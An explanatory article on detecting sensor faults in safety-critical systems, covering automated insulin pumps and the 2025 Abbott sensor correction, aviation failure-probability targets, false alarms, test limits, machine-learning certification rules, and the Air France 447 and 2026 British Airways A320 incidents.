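People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stop their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much insulin can lower it dangerously. An automated insulin delivery system combines a pump, a continuous glucose sensor and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Most systems use only one sensor, a thin filament under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between the cells.

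A constant sensor error disappears from view here just as it did in the hovering drone. Suppose the algorithm aims for 110 mg/dL and has had time to settle, with no meals or exercise to disturb it:

| Sensor error | Glucose on the display | True glucose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 |
| Reads 40 too low | 110 | 150 |
| Reads 40 too high | 110 | 70 |

A sensor that reads too high is the more urgent danger, because the pump adds insulin that it can't take back, and blood glucose can fall below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood glucose. Paracetamol can cause falsely high readings in some sensor models by reacting at the electrode. A sensor that reads too low makes the pump deliver too little insulin. Over many hours, a severe shortage can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

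#### Pressure on the sensor

Sleeping on a glucose sensor can cause a false low reading because the pressure squeezes the surrounding tissue and restricts the supply of fresh fluid. Suppose the true glucose is steady at 140 mg/dL, but the reading falls to 60 in ten minutes. A rate-of-change check would flag this fall because 8 mg/dL per minute is about twice as fast as glucose normally changes. If the same fall took 40 minutes, the rate would be a believable 2 mg/dL per minute, and the check would not flag it.

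The pump then stops delivering insulin. This is sensible even though the reading is wrong, because a short pause does little harm if the glucose is really 140 and could prevent an emergency if it is really 60. The pump can stop without determining which value is correct, much as the redesigned MCAS can stop when its two vanes disagree. The recovery is riskier because the reading climbs back to the true value when the person rolls over, and an algorithm that treats this as a real rise may deliver extra insulin.

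#### Checks in the pump

The insulin pump systems Omnipod 5 and Tandem's Control-IQ stop adjusting insulin to the glucose sensor after about 20 minutes without data and fall back on a preset or limited rate. This protects against missing readings but not against readings that are wrong but plausible.

Other checks examine the pump's own behaviour. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an earlier system, left its automatic mode if it had delivered insulin at the maximum rate for four hours or at the minimum rate for two and a half. A long period at either limit suggests that the insulin isn't having the expected effect, perhaps because of a bad sensor, a blocked tube or illness. But the check can miss a moderate constant error, because the pump may deliver insulin at an ordinary rate once the glucose has settled at the wrong level, as in the table.

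The 670G could also prompt the user for a fingerstick test, in which a separate meter measures the glucose in a drop of blood. Because this measurement is independent of the sensor, it can expose a constant bias. But continuous sensors were meant to reduce this work for the user, so a pump can't require a test every few minutes.

#### The Abbott sensor correction

A manufacturing fault can make a sensor read incorrectly from the day the user puts it on, so a rate check has no sudden change to detect. In November 2025, Abbott announced a correction, a type of recall, for certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors after internal testing found that some could give incorrectly low readings. The company traced the problem to one production line and said about three million sensors in the United States were affected.

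According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the problem as of 14 November 2025. Abbott said that 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. These reports don't establish that the sensors caused each injury or death. They also cover all users, many of whom decide their own doses, so they don't measure the risk from automated pumps. The FDA warned that false low readings over a long period could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. Some automated pumps work with the Libre 3 Plus, and they would reduce insulin themselves in response to such readings.

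Replacing a suspect sensor with another from the same batch might reproduce the error. Abbott told users to check their serial numbers, stop using affected sensors, and rely on a blood glucose meter when a sensor reading didn't match their symptoms.

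## How reliable must detection be, and what must follow an alarm?

An airliner's crew has no independent way to check most of the aircraft's readings, whereas a person who doubts a glucose sensor can test a drop of blood. The manufacturer therefore has to show before the aircraft enters service that dangerous failures will be rare enough. This requirement limits how many faults a fault detector may miss and how long it may take to detect the others.

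### From a safety target to a miss rate

Suppose that every undetected fault in a certain sensor causes an accident. The accident rate is then

fault rate × chance that the detector misses a fault

If a sensor develops a dangerous fault once in 100,000 flight hours and the target is at most one accident in a billion flight hours, the detector can miss at most one fault in 10,000. The target covers all the faults that can cause the same accident, so if five such sensors could each cause it, the detector can miss at most one fault in 50,000.

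The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided this rate among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

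FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for manufacturers, sets a target for each level of severity. The last column applies these targets to the example sensor:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Faults the detector may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 | No limit from this calculation |
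| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

For the two rarer levels, "about" means that a calculated probability up to three times the target may still be acceptable. But the FAA considers a purely numerical analysis generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

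### No single failure may be catastrophic

The binding rule behind the guidance is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). It applies to manufacturers seeking certification of large aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure".

The second requirement applies no matter how unlikely the failure is. The designer must assume that any single component can fail on any flight. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example when a failure is so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen.

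A detector can meet the one-in-10,000 limit and still break this rule. Suppose it catches every fault except a vane that freezes at a believable angle, which accounts for one fault in 10,000. The average miss rate is acceptable, but a single frozen vane is enough to cause the accident. The designer has to add protection against that fault, such as a second kind of measurement.

The detector can also break without anyone noticing. The FAA calls this a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it occurs. If a dead detector and a sensor fault would together be catastrophic, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the 2024 rule sets three further conditions:

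- Adding more fault tolerance must be impractical.
- With one hidden failure already present, the remaining risk must still be "remote", about 1 in 100,000 per hour.
- The combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

In the example, the overall target is stricter than the last condition. Suppose the detector dies silently once in a million hours and mechanics test it at regular intervals. On average it has then been dead for half an interval when they find out, so

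average chance that the detector is dead = test interval / 2 million hours

To keep the chance that the detector has failed unnoticed to 1 in 10,000, mechanics have to test it every 200 hours. If the aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, an annual test would raise that chance to 15 in 10,000. Even the 200-hour interval leaves no allowance for faults that a working detector misses. A self-test before every flight would be easier, if it exercises the whole detector. Where safety depends on a maintenance test, the FAA requires the manufacturer to include it in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions.

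### Rare faults and false alarms

When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If a fleet flies a million hours a year with the example sensor, it will have about ten real faults. A detector that catches all ten but raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours will also raise 1,000 false alarms that year, so only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 hours. If the software compares two sensors 20 times a second, it makes 72,000 comparisons an hour, so the chance of a false alarm on each one can be no more than about 1.4 in 10 billion. For independent noise that follows a bell curve, this requires an alarm threshold of about 6.4 standard deviations. Real noise often has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the threshold might have to be higher.

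Such a high threshold makes real faults harder to catch. If a fault shifts the difference between the sensors by five standard deviations, only about 8% of the comparisons exceed the threshold. The detector gets 20 chances a second, however, so its miss rate depends on how long it may wait:

| Time allowed | Chance that no alarm has sounded |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 19% |
| 2 seconds | 3.4% |
| 4 seconds | 0.12% |
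| 5.5 seconds | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A miss rate means little without the time allowed for detection. This detector meets the target if the aircraft can tolerate the wrong reading for 5.5 seconds, but it misses nearly 2,000 times as many faults as the target allows if the limit is one second.

### Time to alert

The deadline follows from what the fault does to the vehicle:

time for detection = time until the danger − time needed for the response

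For example, a drone descends at 2 m/s and needs three seconds to stop. If a fault occurs 20 m above the trees, the drone will reach them in ten seconds, so the detector has seven seconds to raise an alarm. An alarm after eight seconds would correctly report the fault but come too late to prevent a collision, so for this purpose it counts as a miss. The late alerts that NHTSA found in some Tesla crashes would also count as misses.

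International standards for satellite navigation set a deadline for warning the crew when the position error exceeds its limit, called the time to alert. For a Category I precision approach, in which the aircraft descends on instruments to about 200 ft, the time to alert is six seconds.

Slow drifts leave more time, but a detector can still be too late. If the drone with the drifting barometer were hovering 20 m above the trees, the cumulative test with the higher alarm limit would trigger at about the moment the drone reached them. With the lower limit, the test would trigger with about 15 m to spare, but it would also give far more false alarms.

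### Why testing alone can't show such rates

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether tests could demonstrate these targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The difficulty is visible in a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate r, the chance that it survives T hours of testing without a failure is

e^(−rT)

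To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below r per hour, a tester needs about 3/r hours without a single failure, because a system failing at rate r would have about a 5% chance of running that long without one. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 342 years.

The detector's own target is much easier to test, but only with simulated faults. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faults with no misses, or about 47,000 with one. A simulator can produce that many in a day. Real faults occur once in 100,000 hours, so collecting 30,000 of them would again take an impossible three billion flight hours.

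The simulated faults therefore have to resemble the real ones very closely. If one real fault in 1,000 is of a kind that nobody simulated, and the detector misses that kind, its true miss rate is at least ten times the target, even if it caught every simulated fault.

Testing two detectors separately shows how reliable the pair is only if they miss faults independently. If each misses one fault in 100, which takes only about 300 faults to test, and their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If 5% of each detector's misses are on faults that defeat both, the pair misses about six in 10,000. Butler and Finelli rejected the same reliance on independence for duplicate programs, because showing that the programs fail independently at such low rates would again take an impractical amount of testing.

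Reliability is harder to establish for a learned detector than for other detectors. Its errors depend on its training examples, and the same engineers often generate the training and test faults with the same simulator, so a kind of fault missing from one set is also missing from the other. Retraining the network on new data also changes its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so earlier test results no longer fully apply.

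Research results are still far from these targets. The walking-robot monitor by Ziegler and colleagues raised no alarm in 186 of 640 faulty episodes (29%). It raised no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes, but if these lasted 20 seconds each like the others, they total only 21 minutes, and the true rate could be as high as eight false alarms an hour. The researchers claimed only to show that the diagnosis could work.

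### Rules for machine learning in 2026

Aviation authorities have long dealt with the limits of testing by regulating how engineers develop software. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test that code. The FAA calls this development assurance and says that using it systematically gives more confidence that engineers have found and corrected their errors. Neural networks don't fit this process well because a requirement such as "recognise a frozen vane" corresponds to no particular lines of code, only to training examples and millions of numerical weights.

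Several bodies are adapting the method:

- EASA published guidance on machine learning in stages and followed it in November 2025 with its first proposal for AI rules in aviation, which was open for comment until February 2026. Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the training data and the learning process. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them.
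- SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in late 2025. Its first edition concentrates on systems that finish learning before they enter service, which leaves out any that keep learning in flight.
- The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a faster and more provisional kind of document than a full standard. It supplements the existing standards on malfunctions in a car's electronics and on hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera that can't see through fog.

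Requiring representative data makes sense because a good test score is misleading when the test faults are unrepresentative. But no process can guarantee that the engineers have thought of every fault. For a catastrophic failure condition, adding a conventional check alongside the learned detector is easier to justify than claiming that the detector misses only one fault in 10,000.

### What the system can do after an alarm

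Detection prevents an accident only if the response works. For the example sensor, the accident rate is approximately

fault rate × (chance of a miss + chance that the response fails) + false-alarm rate × chance that an unnecessary response causes an accident

Suppose the target is at most one accident per billion hours, and a real fault occurs once every 100,000 hours. If the response to an alarm fails once in 100 times, real faults cause an accident every 10 million hours even with a perfect detector, which is 100 times too often. False alarms can be just as damaging. If there is one false alarm per 1,000 hours and the response to it causes an accident once in a million times, false alarms alone cause one accident per billion hours, which leaves no allowance for real faults.

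The mildest response is to carry on with the remaining channels. In June 2019, a British Airways Boeing 747 bound for Phoenix had unreliable airspeed and a stall warning after leaving Heathrow. AeroInside's *British Airways B744 near London on Jun 9th 2019, unreliable airspeed* (2020) quotes British investigators as saying that isolating the right-hand air data computer and using the centre one allowed the aircraft to continue without compromising safety. It flew five more sectors, with some restrictions, before engineers fully resolved the problem. This response works when the system can identify the faulty channel and the other channels don't share the cause of the fault.

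If all the channels measuring a quantity are suspect, the system can switch to a fallback controller that doesn't use that quantity. An aircraft without airspeed readings can hold a known pitch angle and engine thrust, which together keep it near a known speed. Pitch comes from gyros, so ice on the airspeed probes doesn't affect it. This independence is essential, because a Simplex fallback that reads the same inaccurate barometer repeats the error. Holding pitch and thrust works only temporarily, because the right values change with weight and altitude.

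A car or a delivery robot can stop after an alarm, unlike an airliner in flight, but it has to keep steering until it is at rest. A car that brakes gently from 30 m/s (108 km/h) at 3 m/s² needs ten seconds and 150 m to stop. If fog has disabled its cameras, it has to cover that distance using the last good image or another sensor, and it may then be standing in a traffic lane where the next driver can't see it.

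The last possibility is to hand over to a person, who can use evidence that the software doesn't use. But a person needs time to understand what has happened, and the alarm often comes at a difficult moment. The 2024 rule requires systems to inform the crew of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act, and to alert them whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly degrades handling. The FAA's definition of a hazardous failure includes a workload so heavy that the crew can't be relied on to perform their tasks accurately or completely, so a safety case can't count on a correct response from a crew in that state.

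False warnings add to the workload. The changes required across the 737 MAX fleet also let pilots silence overspeed warnings, according to AVweb.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the software of an Airbus A330 detected a sensor fault and handed control to the pilots, who lost control of the aircraft within about a minute. The aircraft, Air France flight 447, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 ft with 228 people on board. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, causing their readings to disagree.

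The computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust rather than act on the wrong speeds, and they changed the flight controls from normal law to alternate law. Normal law prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, but alternate law lacks this protection, which depends on reliable air data.

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
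|---|---|
| 0 s | The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 11 s | The pilot who is not flying says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| About 1 min 40 s | The captain returns, and moments later the measured speeds become invalid and the warning stops |
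| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The nose had been about 2.5° above the horizon in cruise. The co-pilot who was flying raised it to 11° within ten seconds of the crew noticing the problem. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft and lost speed, and he kept making nose-up inputs after the stall warning began. His colleague read the fault messages aloud in a disorganised way and told him several times to descend. The two messages he mentioned, the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law, were consequences of the fault. Neither man connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it.

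The original fault ended within about a minute, but the aircraft fell for more than three minutes afterwards. The sensors' recovery did not help, because by then the aircraft was in a stall that the crew had not recognised. The crew also could not rely on the stall warning, which cut out at low measured speeds.

Because the turbulence was slight and the attitude and engines were normal, a fallback that held the earlier pitch and thrust would probably have kept the aircraft flying safely during the half-minute when the left airspeed reading was wrong. Instead, the design relied on two surprised pilots to choose that response, just as it removed the protection against the most dangerous mistake they could make.

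It is still disputed whether this was the crew's failure or the companies'. Most of the causes BEA lists concern the crew's actions. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but the Paris appeal court convicted both on 21 May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. The prosecution's case concerned training for iced probes and warnings to airlines, and both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

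The answer matters less to a designer than to a court. If airspeed readings failed once in 100,000 hours, crews would have to cope in all but one case in 10,000 to meet the target for catastrophic failures, which seems very hard to show for a sudden emergency at night. Training can still make crews more likely to cope. AeroCorner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* reports that after the accident, practice in flying with unreliable airspeed and degraded controls became a standard part of pilots' recurrent training.

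### The British Airways A320 incident of July 2026

A British Airways crew faced a related problem much closer to the ground on 6 July 2026. Their Airbus A320 was approaching Heathrow when one of its air data references, the units that calculate airspeed and altitude, failed. The failure triggered a stall warning, according to BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, which summarises the notification from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The crew flew in alternate law and declared an urgency. A second stall warning came at 3,000 ft, followed by a "possible aggressive recovery", and the crew upgraded the call to a mayday. The aircraft landed without further incident.

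IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports, citing the AAIB, that the aircraft descended to about 2,200 ft during the recovery. The AAIB has classified the event as a serious incident involving loss of control in flight. It has not said that the aircraft stalled or that a pilot made an error, although some newspapers have claimed both.

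It is also unknown why the unit failed and why the controls changed to alternate law. On the Lufthansa A321, the computers dropped stall protection only when they no longer had two accepted sources, whereas the AAIB's notification mentions a single failed unit. The AAIB also hasn't said whether the second warning was genuine. The recovery may have prevented a stall if it was, but if the warning was false, the crew lost about 800 ft at low altitude unnecessarily.
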